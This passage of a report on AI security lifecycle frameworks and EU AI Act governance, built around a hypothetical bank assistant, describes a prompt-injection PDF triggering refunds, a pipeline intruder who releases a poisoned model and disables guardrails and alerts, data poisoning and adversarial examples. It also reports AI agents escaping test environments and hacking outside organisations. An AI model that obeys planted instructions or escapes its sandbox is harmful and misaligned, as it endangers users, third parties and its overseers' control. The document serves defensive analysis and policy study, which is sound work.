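Dividing the lifecycle into many stages can also scatter responsibility. The merchant's PDF passes through five of the 32 stages: the vector store, retrieval, input validation, inference and permission control. If each had a different owner, all five owners might assume that someone else would stop the hidden instruction. With a single "operation" phase, one person would at least have to consider the whole route.

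A finer list, however, prevents mistakes that a coarse one allows. ETSI's text is unclear about testing a model before compressing it. The 32-stage model puts optimisation just before evaluation, so a bank that followed the order would test the version its customers will use. The 32-stage model also has a heading in the application layer for the refund tool's spending limit, which ETSI puts under design.

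Companies can adopt the model in three tiers, which is meant to reduce the burden of using it. In the first, a company uses only the four layers and the three points where responsibility passes from one layer to the next. In the second, it keeps its existing framework and adds the 13 new stages. The third tier, for organisations whose security work is more mature, includes all 32 stages and the operational pillar.

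The first tier takes little effort to apply, but it loses nearly everything that distinguishes the lifecycle model. Its four layers are about as coarse as ETSI's five phases, and one of them recombines supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

The second tier is more useful. About eight of its 13 additions require work by the bank itself: provenance, optimisation, red teaming, updates, the bill of materials, input validation, permission control and decommissioning. Signing mostly means checking the developer's signature. Annotation, synthetic data and preference training happened before the bank downloaded anything, so it can only ask the developer about them. It can set aside multi-model systems until it runs more than one language model. Even a small team can manage eight headings on top of ETSI's standard.

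Batzolis and colleagues add that a company that skips a stage takes on the associated risk, and that their model at least makes the omission visible. This is a reasonable defence of a long list. A bank whose framework never mentions red teaming may skip it without realising that it has made a decision. If the framework lists red teaming and the bank records that it was not done, someone can question that decision later.

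For each stage, however, the paper gives only a few example threats and cites research on them. It doesn't set out controls. A planned follow-up literature review would match known threats and defences to every stage. Until that exists, a company that adopts all 32 stages will have to find most of the measures in ETSI's provisions, NIST's taxonomy or MITRE's list of mitigations.

How finely to divide the lifecycle probably depends on the organisation. Splitting a stage is worthwhile if it changes who does the work or which check they run. A large developer has one group writing examples and another ranking responses, and each needs different checks, so separate stages make sense. The bank's vector store and retrieval software may have the same three engineers and the same access rules, in which case separate stages would mostly add paperwork.

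### Could two analysts draw the same boundaries?

Batzolis and colleagues call their rule "a guiding heuristic rather than a formal decision procedure". It puts a boundary where a change "materially" alters the security concerns, but the paper sets no threshold for what counts as material, so people who apply the rule in good faith could divide the lifecycle differently.

Applied strictly, the rule would split preference training into two stages. Evaluators produce the rankings and engineers train the reward model, so both the people and the artefacts differ, and the paper describes a separate attack on each artefact.

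An analyst might reasonably combine data provenance and the AI bill of materials into one stage. Both record where something came from, and the paper lists nearly the same two threats for each, forgery and the disclosure of too much detail. The paper keeps them separate because provenance belongs to the data layer and the bill of materials belongs to distribution.

The feedback loop is a harder case. When the bank trains next month's model on customers' conversations, end users can influence the training data, which they normally can't reach. Under the rule, this should be a new stage because both the threat actor and the access have changed. Batzolis and colleagues recognise the danger but divide the loop among feedback collection, data sourcing and one part of the operational pillar, so the bank would have to look in three places to see the whole attack.

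Some of the 32 are also not stages in the ordinary sense. Pre-training has a beginning and an end, but input validation is a defence that runs during inference, every time someone sends a message. The authors separate it because attackers study and evade the filters, which is a good reason to make someone responsible for them. But if defences can count as stages, the list has no natural limit, and a spam filter or a backup system might also qualify.

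Researchers could measure how much these judgements vary. When Wang and colleagues labelled their vulnerabilities, two of them worked independently on a sample and then calculated Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their first score was 0.65, and it rose to 0.91 on a new sample after they clarified their definitions and trained on them.

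That is encouraging, but it measures how well two people can sort items into categories after agreeing on what the categories mean. Choosing the categories is harder. Wang and colleagues first reported 13 lifecycle stages, but in the later version of their study they report 12 for their 529 vulnerabilities. Nobody has published a similar test of the rule behind the 32 stages, though it would be simple enough to give several analysts the rule and a list of activities and compare where they put the boundaries.

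The rule also depends on what researchers have already studied. Batzolis and colleagues call it conservative and accept that it may miss real distinctions that lack enough published work. One possible example is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the answer. The artefact is the checking program, and the engineers who write it are the people who can corrupt it. The paper defines its alignment stage as training on preferences, so this kind of training has no clear place among the 32.

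## Operations as a stage or as a layer across all stages

Every month the bank updates its assistant by running a chain of scripts that collect recent chats, start the fine-tuning, run the tests, store the new weights and install them on the live server. Engineers call such a chain a release pipeline. It is used in nearly every stage of the model's life, so it doesn't fit neatly into any one of them, and Batzolis and colleagues put it in a separate operational layer alongside their 32 stages.

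Frameworks with broad phases put operations after deployment, as in RAND's "operate" phase and ETSI's maintenance phase. One practical reason is that outages, complaints and attacks by users begin at launch, so a company needs someone on call from that day.

People who work in MLOps (machine-learning operations, the practices for building, releasing and running models) automate, version and monitor from the first dataset on, because a team that doesn't know which data produced which model can't repeat a result or undo a mistake. LLMOps applies the same idea to language models. If this approach is right, monitoring that begins at launch is too late, because a poisoned file may have entered the dataset a year earlier.

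### Adding security to MLOps

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, set out how to build security into MLOps, starting with who does what. They define eight roles.

| Role | Main security work |
|---|---|
| Business stakeholder | Sets strategy and policy |
| Solution architect | Designs the system to be secure and models threats |
| Data scientist | Trains models that resist attack and protect privacy |
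| Data engineer | Protects data during collection and preparation |
| Software engineer | Writes secure code |
| DevOps engineer | Secures automated releases and monitoring |
| MLOps engineer | Coordinates the four technical roles above and runs the pipeline |
| SecMLOps engineer | Tests security, watches the system and leads the response to incidents |

These roles work through four stages. In research and planning, they list what needs protection, model the threats and write security policies. In design, they choose the model, the data sources and the technology. Development covers everything from collecting data to exporting the model, with restricted access to the training environment. Deployment includes tests against adversarial inputs, monitoring, incident response and updates.

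Monitoring belongs to the last stage, but the people and records that support it are also part of earlier stages. In the paper's case study, the SecMLOps engineer has a primary role in six of the seven steps, and five of those six belong to research and planning. Each model also has a signed record of its dataset versions, settings and training machines, and two people have to approve every new version.

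The records matter because attackers can exploit routine operations. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who slowly shifts a model's inputs so that the change looks like ordinary data drift. A fraud ring could do this to the bank's fraud model by making its payments a little stranger each month, until the retrained model treats them as normal. They propose checking new data for poisoning before each retraining and keeping old versions to return to.

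### What the case study measured

The case study is a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars, trained on 2,975 street photographs and tested on 500. Zhang and colleagues attacked it in three ways. They poisoned 10% of the training labels, moving the marked centre of a pedestrian onto something like a tree or a streetlight. They also altered test images with two known methods. DeepFool searches step by step for a tiny change that makes the model err. The fast gradient sign method makes a single change:

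x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the model's error on it, and ε, set to 0.03, limits how much each pixel can change. The sign of the gradient shows which direction increases the error.

The defended model combined four techniques: mixing patches from different training images, stopping training early, training on attacked images (adversarial training), and distillation, which passes what one model has learned to another. The table gives the miss rate, the share of reasonably visible pedestrians that the detector misses, averaged on a logarithmic scale over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image.

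| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoned labels and fast gradient sign method | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoned labels and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The improvement is large, but the defended system misses 1.5 percentage points more pedestrians when there is no attack. The defences also have to be set carefully. In a separate experiment, the strongest adversarial training took 450 rounds to converge instead of 290 and ended with a miss rate of 23.65%, apparently on unattacked images, which is higher than the undefended model's miss rate after poisoning.

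The security measures also raised average processing time from 39 to 47 milliseconds, and monitoring used 2.3 gigabytes more memory and 12–15% more processor time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slower processing to adversarial training, but that would not be expected to slow a model, because it changes the weights and not the size. The delay may come from checking the inputs, which they say takes 5 to 8 milliseconds per image. Quantising the model cut the extra processing time to 8% but kept only 94% of the robustness.

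The experiment compares a model that has four defences with one that has none. It doesn't test the roles, the signed records or the release pipeline. Adversarial training with early stopping sometimes did as well as all four defences together, and the researchers tuned the defences against the same attacks they report. They credit part of the result to "continuous monitoring and adaptation", but the comparison contains no monitoring. Testing the framework would require attacking the pipelines of a team that uses it and a team that doesn't.

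### NIST's advice on monitoring before launch

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024; NIST SP 800-218A) extends NIST's general framework for writing secure software to AI. It leaves out operations but still recommends monitoring. It groups tasks under four headings (preparing the organisation, protecting software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities), none of which is a lifecycle stage.

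Booth and colleagues add six tasks for AI to the general framework. Three of them call for continuous monitoring during development. Teams should monitor how software behaves in their development environments and keep checking that nobody has altered the training data or the weights. Under an older task, they should also monitor training activity in the pipeline and changes to the registry of approved models. This supports the MLOps view fairly well, because Booth and colleagues were not asked to cover operations but still needed to include monitoring.

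Some of Booth and colleagues' advice is more detailed than ETSI's. They list preference-training data separately from fine-tuning data, and recommend storing reward models apart from other models and from data. They also recommend retesting a model whenever a team retrains it or adds a new data source, which for the bank means a full set of tests every month.

Booth and colleagues cover the stages from finding data to building the model into other software. They exclude deployment and operation, along with most of data governance. Some of their advice still applies to operation, since they recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, and deciding in advance when to stop using it or return to an earlier version. But they give no advice on what the refund tool may do in the live service, or on what should happen to the weights once the bank stops using them.

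Part of this may change. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft successor to the general framework, and NIST lists two new practices in it, one for continuous improvement and one for reliable updates. SP 800-218A builds on version 1.1, which has neither.

### One stolen password

Batzolis and colleagues assembled their operational layer from three papers that define LLMOps. The layer has 12 parts, which the table groups by how many of those papers mention each one.

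| Basis in the three papers | Parts of the layer |
|---|---|
| Named in at least two | Release pipelines; experiment tracking and versioning; prompt management; infrastructure; monitoring and drift detection; human feedback; cost management |
| Implied but not named | Guardrails and content safety; automated security and compliance checks |
| Named in one | Choosing and evaluating a base model; managing fine-tuning; automated evaluation and testing |

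Their argument for a layer rests on an example in which an attacker steals the password of the engineer who maintains the bank's release pipeline. The attacker puts a poisoned model into the next release and edits the test records so that the model appears to have passed. The attacker then switches off the guardrails that would catch strange answers and silences the alerts that would reveal the attack.

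A team responsible only for the "operate" stage would see a clean test record and no warnings. The attacker had broken in before the model reached that team, and had disabled the team's monitoring tools. The evaluation team would also miss the break-in, because the attacker had edited the records they rely on.

The example is hypothetical, and the phase frameworks partly address it, since ETSI, NCSC and CISA all call for protecting infrastructure before the operating phase begins. But a bank could secure its pipeline, test records, guardrails and alerts as four separate tasks under different phases and never notice that one password controls them all. Treating operations as a layer across all stages makes the shared password easier to spot.

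SP 800-218A would stop some of this attack. The table sets its recommendations beside the attacker's four steps.

| Attacker's step | What SP 800-218A offers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Release a poisoned model | Minimal access to pipelines and registries; monitoring of changes to models | The stolen password belongs to someone with legitimate access |
| Edit the test records | A task to safeguard the information behind security checks | The task has "low" priority |
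| Switch off guardrails | Guardrails throughout development | Settings in the live service are out of scope |
| Silence the alerts | Alerts about suspicious activity during development | Alerts in the live service are out of scope |

Giving test records low priority seems like a mistake, at least for a company that releases models automatically. If a script installs any model with a passing score, anyone who can edit the score can decide which model customers use. Protecting alerts has since received more attention. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) includes securing the monitors among its ten practices for training and evaluation.

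### Where the 12 parts come from

The derivation of the layer has errors. In their methods section, Batzolis and colleagues count six parts on which the source papers agree and four that close gaps, but in their results they count seven and three.

A larger problem is that they define a gap-closing part as one absent from all three papers, but their table credits all three gap-closing parts to a single paper, by Sinha, Menon and Sagar. The definitions in the text include no category for a part that exactly one paper names.

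The paper's table and its definition of the layer can't both be right. If the table is right, earlier writers had already named or implied all 12 parts and the layer is a compilation, whereas the definition would leave three parts resting on the judgement of Batzolis and colleagues alone. Either way, the paper doesn't show that earlier work overlooked the choice of a base model, the management of fine-tuning or automated testing. The list is still usable, and the stolen-password example still holds because none of its four steps depends on the disputed parts.

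### Who answers for a layer

Treating operations as a layer across all stages risks leaving the work undone, because everyone shares responsibility for it. A stage usually ends with a decision that someone has to make, such as whether to release. Monitoring has no such endpoint, so there is no set date when its absence would become obvious.

Batzolis and colleagues don't say who should own any of the 12 parts. They also list monitoring, evaluation and feedback collection both in the layer and among the 32 stages, so two teams at the bank could each assume that the other was watching the assistant. Zhang and colleagues do assign roles, but they list three primary ones for monitoring and incident response. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party for each component would help.

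Separating accountability from access is safer than giving the whole layer to one platform team. A single team would make it clear who is accountable, but its accounts would control the pipeline, the records, the guardrails and the alerts, recreating the conditions for the attack. One person can instead be accountable for each part, provided that no single account can change all four.

This is harder for small organisations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may have to combine roles, and that doing so weakens the separation of duties. The bank has only three engineers on the assistant, but without hiring anyone it could still send the alerts to its general security team and keep the test records where the release engineer can read but not edit them.

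The bank probably needs to treat operations as both a stage and a layer. On-call support for the live service is a stage because it starts at launch and ends at retirement. The pipeline, records, guardrails and alerts are better treated as a layer across all stages, with a named owner for each.

### What NIST's proof shows about testing before release

Operations matter largely because passing a test once does not ensure that a model stays safe. NIST presented its Gödel-style proof of June 2026 as a reason to give up the "one and done" approach to testing. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the argument.

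Vassilev imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. The company's policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces another one. For any blocked prompt x and number n, consider this statement:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many prompts. A program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker confirms T for one prompt, then output that prompt. Storing n takes about log₂ n bits and the rest of the code has a fixed length, so for a large n this program is shorter than n bits. If its search succeeded, it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never confirms T for any prompt,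 even where T is true.

Vassilev concludes from this that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, and NIST repeats the claim. This goes further than the theorem, because T is about how short a program can produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without settling T. If the bank's assistant accepted only 20 approved questions, for example, it would block every other prompt, however cleverly worded.

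For an assistant that accepts any text, the conclusion is very likely true anyway. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on agents through prompts succeeded almost every time. Real models limit prompt length, so a company could in principle test every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

A pass before release therefore means that the testers found no prompt that works, but one may still exist. Such tests are still worth running, and the first of NIST's three recommendations is constant red-teaming, which is testing that continues after launch. The result applies only to prompts, not to poisoned data or tampered weights, so comparing a file's hash before installing it remains just as useful.

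Vassilev counts monitoring among the guardrails that the theorem limits, so a monitor with fixed rules has blind spots too, and the proof does not show that monitoring works. NIST's second recommendation, constant updates, rests on a practical argument. Each new rule can defeat prompts that worked before, and the proof gives attackers no method for finding others that work, so finding the next one may eventually take more effort than it is worth. NIST doesn't estimate that effort or say how often a company should update.

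The third recommendation is to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds, which is what the bank's spending limit on refunds is for.

Frequent updates also give an intruder in the release pipeline more chances to hide something among legitimate changes, and they leave engineers less time to examine each change. If the bank revised its guardrails daily instead of monthly, the intruder would have about 30 chances a month instead of one. The bank should keep its test records and alerts where the pipeline can't access them before it starts updating more often.

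## Management standards and law, and how they attach to stages

Assigning a named owner to the bank's test records and alerts is a governance decision, and so is checking a year later that the owner still does the job. Three documents dominate the governance side of AI security: a voluntary framework from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) distinguishes them by subject, with NIST's framework covering how to manage AI risk, the ISO standard how an organisation should govern AI, and the Act what the law requires.

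### NIST: govern, map, measure, manage

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them.

For the bank, mapping would include noticing that merchants' PDFs now reach the assistant. Staff could measure the risk by planting hidden instructions in test documents and counting how many refunds go through. They could then manage it by setting a spending limit or removing the refund tool.

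The best argument for this approach is that risk depends on the setting, including whether a model can pay out money. Because NIST describes outcomes instead of techniques, its framework should also suit many kinds of system and, like broad phases, go out of date slowly.

The framework lacks technical detail. Only one of its 72 subcategories, Measure 2.7, is specifically about evaluating security and resilience, and it doesn't list any attacks. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that covers 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions.

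The framework is voluntary, but legislators have sometimes given it legal weight. According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI law let companies base a legal defence on the framework or on ISO/IEC 42001, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. NIST is now revising the framework, and the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would not affect the security content.

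### ISO/IEC 42001: a cycle that an auditor can certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which follows a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. The bank would plan how it updates the assistant, carry out the updates, compare the results with the plan, and correct what went wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The company records which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. Certification typically lasts three years, with an audit each year.

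Those annual audits are the standard's greatest strength. Security often declines slowly in organisations that once did things properly, for example when staff stop reading the logs, and an auditor who returns every year has some chance of noticing. The standard also shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001, the main information security standard, so a bank already certified to it can extend its existing system.

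A certificate covers the organisation's processes, not any particular model. An auditor could confirm that the bank follows its procedure for checking downloaded weights without finding out whether the weights contain a backdoor.

### The EU AI Act: duties by risk and role

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires that users be told that certain other systems, such as chatbots, are AI. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has one developed and offers or uses it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties. General-purpose models, such as the one underneath the bank's assistant, have separate rules.

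The best argument for the Act is that a supplier must meet a legal duty even when its customer has too little bargaining power to insist on it.

Four articles matter most for security.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage the data for training and testing, including its origin, labelling and biases |
| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
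| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and its hardware |

Article 15, the closest thing in the Act to a catalogue of attacks, lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, although that might count as an input designed to make a model err.

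Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 is likely to apply to the bank's two systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit scoring but excludes the detection of financial fraud, and it doesn't mention customer service. The bank would have to meet both articles if it built a model to help decide who gets a loan. The bank's main duty under the Act for the assistant is to make sure customers know they are talking to AI. Banking and data-protection law still apply.

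Under Article 53, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, doesn't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. The bank may therefore get only a public summary of the training content from the developer of its open-weight model.

The security duty in Article 55 also applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act sets no cybersecurity requirement for other general-purpose models.

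### The code of practice and the missing standard

Providers can use the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Signatories define which attackers they are protecting against, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and adopt security measures to match. Most of these measures are meant to prevent theft or leaks of unreleased weights. A signatory can skip them for a model that is less capable than one the public can already download.

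The chapter also covers decisions made during training. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes measures that require signatories to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue development only if they judge those risks acceptable.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems. If the European Commission lists the final version in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will assume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Dhiman warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no such effect, and that treating one as proof of legal compliance is "a category error with liability consequences". ETSI's EN 304 223 isn't a harmonised standard, so it doesn't have this effect either.

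The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were slow to arrive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July. The table combines dates from Dhiman and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans |
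| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

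Articles 10 and 15 therefore don't bind anyone yet.

### Nine categories on the lifecycle

To find the rules for collecting old chats, the bank's data team would have to search all three documents. Batzolis and colleagues try to make this easier by assigning each provision to the part of the lifecycle where the activity it covers takes place. They group the provisions into nine categories, which make up the governance pillar of their 32-stage model.

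| Category | Layer of the lifecycle | Examples of provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Data | AI Act Article 10; NIST Map 4 (third-party risks) |
| Model safety and alignment | Model | Article 55; NIST Measure 1 and 2 |
| Transparency and documentation | Between model and distribution | Article 11 (technical documentation); ISO clause 7.5 |
| Regulatory compliance | Distribution | Article 43 (conformity assessment); NIST Manage 1 |
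| Human oversight and control | Application | Article 14; ISO control A.9.3 |
| Incident response | Application | Articles 72 and 73; ISO clause 10 |
| Risk management | All | NIST Govern; ISO clause 5 (leadership) |
| Ethics and responsible AI | All | NIST Map 5 (effects on society); ISO controls A.6 |
| Audit and continuous improvement | All | NIST Measure; ISO clauses 9 and 10 |

The mapping is a useful index, but some entries are in odd places. It puts section A.6 of the ISO annex under ethics, although that section has separate controls for specifying, developing, verifying, deploying and operating a system. These controls also contradict Batzolis and colleagues' claim that none of the three instruments relates its requirements to specific lifecycle stages. For data governance, the mapping cites A.4, on resources, but not A.7, which covers how an organisation acquires data, checks its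 quality and records its provenance.

The published table omits Article 15, the Act's main article on cybersecurity. Batzolis and colleagues call the table a representative excerpt, but the omission is strange in a security-oriented mapping. Article 15 would also be hard to place in one layer because it covers attacks both during training (data poisoning) and after launch (evasion).

### What has to pass at each handover

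Batzolis and colleagues also identify three points where responsibility changes hands.

| Handover | What must pass |
|---|---|
| Data to model | Provenance records, bias assessments, consent documents and summaries of the training data |
| Model to distribution | Declarations of conformity, technical documentation, model cards and, for general-purpose models, transparency reports |
| Provider to deployer | Main responsibility for human oversight, logging and telling users they are dealing with AI |

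When data passes to the model team, no outside body checks that the records are complete before training starts. If the bank's data staff lose track of which customers agreed to let it use their chats, testing the finished model won't recover that information.

Batzolis and colleagues consider model release the most consequential handover, because the Act's legal roles take effect there and missing documents are hard to replace later. After the last handover, the deployer is responsible for a system built on decisions it usually can't see. The provider must still monitor the system on the market and help with incidents.

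The paper lists duties for this last handover but no documents. Article 13 of the Act, however, requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, cybersecurity and means of human oversight.

The mapping also assigns deployers the wrong articles. It makes them accountable for logging under Article 12 and oversight under Article 14, which set requirements for how the provider builds the system. The deployer's duties under Article 26 include assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. A bank that relied on the mapping might buy a loan-scoring system that its staff couldn't override and assume it had to fix this itself, when the provider should not have sold the system in that state.

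The bank both built the assistant and uses it, so the handover from provider to deployer takes place inside the bank. The bank probably doesn't also become the provider of the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

### Decisions early, evidence late?

Batzolis and colleagues sort 33 provisions by whether they shape decisions, such as what data to use, or produce evidence, such as logs and reports. They count 10 of the 11 provisions on the data and model layers as shaping decisions, and all 22 on the later layers as producing evidence. They conclude that a company could meet every requirement on the later layers even if nobody had verified its earlier decisions.

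The worry is reasonable, because if a backdoor entered the bank's model during preference training, even perfect operating logs would record the damage but not prevent it.

The count is less reliable than it looks. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is interpretive and that other analysts might move some provisions to neighbouring stages, though they expect the pattern to hold. They don't discuss the main weakness, which is how provisions are sorted into those that shape decisions and those that produce evidence. The paper describes the Act's rules for general-purpose models as producing evidence, yet two of those rules, on the training summary and on adversarial testing, are among the 11 early provisions. If both produce evidence, at most nine of the 11 can shape decisions.

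Some of the later provisions also shape decisions. NIST's Manage 1 includes deciding whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a system. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee, and ISO clause 10 requires an organisation to correct its failures. Reclassifying these three would raise the number of later provisions that shape decisions from the paper's count of zero to 3 of 22 (14%), still far below the 9 of 11 early ones (82%).

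The totals are also hard to reproduce. Counting every article and clause in the table separately gives 11 early provisions and 24 later ones, while counting a range such as "Articles 16–17" once gives 10 and 22. Many provisions also fit both groups. For example, Article 10 governs how a provider chooses its data, and the provider then has to document those choices.

### Is enforcement absent from the early stages?

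The Act contradicts Batzolis and colleagues' further claim that enforcement "is absent" from the data and model layers. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text, which requires a provider's data practices to cover "the relevant design choices" and the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. Article 16 obliges providers of high-risk systems to meet these requirements. Under Article 99, a breach carries the same maximum fine that the paper cites for the later stages. Article 74 also lets national authorities demand the training data.

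The claim that enforcement is absent is closer to the truth in practice, for a reason the paper doesn't give. Article 10 doesn't apply until December 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet. Even after that, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, will assess their own conformity. An outsider may look at the training data only after launch, if at all. It would be fair to make the narrower criticism that the Act provides for little independent checking before release.

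For general-purpose models, the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Detailed rules followed on August 10, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, including every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Evaluators can therefore examine the trained model itself instead of relying on the provider's account, which would omit any backdoor introduced by poisoning that the provider hasn't found.

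Under the new rules, in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This contradicts the technology lawyer Barry Scannell, who told MLex (2026) that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can't keep them off the European market. He is more convincing when he says that a restriction might make little difference if people can still get the model online.

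The powers also change the Commission's bargaining position. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider that refuses a similar demand now risks a fine for the refusal alone. The paper by Batzolis and colleagues came out in the month these powers began, so it may reflect the earlier situation.

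It is less clear how much the Commission can do with its powers. Pisonero Hernández puts the number of staff working on AI safety at 40 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. MLex reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. These requests produce documents, so for now the Commission is mostly collecting the kind of evidence that Batzolis and colleagues consider insufficient.

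### Does the law cover testing before release?

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions". On a broad reading, a developer could do everything from collecting data to final evaluation without being covered by the Act.

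The question became urgent after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach.

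The plain wording of Article 2(8) supports them, since the companies were testing their models. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, held outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that breaks out by accident doesn't fit that description well.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, sets out the legal argument. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. On this view, the Act could apply while a model is available only internally,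 as GPT-4 was at OpenAI for six months before its release.

The same recital also supports the opposite argument. It says the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a security test is such a process. The Commission could answer that hacking an outside organisation affects people's rights, whatever the company intended.

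Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, because research has to be the model's only purpose. He borrows from EU chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of the work, to separate scientific research from product development. A small model deliberately trained with a backdoor for researchers to study would probably qualify, but a model that a company uses to improve its next product would not. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an uncertain guide, since CERN's particle collider is enormous but is still used for scientific research.

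The Commission may not have to decide whether the tests themselves fall under the Act. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it, and the code of practice applies this duty before release. If a company later puts the model on the market, the Commission could say the company's risk assessment was inadequate from the start. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg. This argument looks like the Commission's best route, but it wouldn't cover a model the company never released.

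*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics may come under the Act when they publish models or code alongside their papers on public platforms. A broad exemption could also have the perverse effect of leaving a university with legal duties for a small published model while a large company had none for its most capable unreleased model.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's plan to assess incidents case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the broad reading is right.

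Stanciuc reported that, as of December 6, 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Developers can't be sure which of their tests the Act covers until the Commission reaches a decision that survives in court.

### One taxonomy for all three

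Dhiman proposes to combine the three instruments in a single taxonomy so that a company doesn't have to run three separate programmes. It compares them on five "layers": their purpose, what they govern, how they define risk, their controls, and the evidence they require. It then sorts their content into eight domains:

- accountability
- risk and impact assessment
- data governance
- transparency and records
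- human oversight
- robustness, accuracy and security
- monitoring after release
- suppliers and general-purpose models

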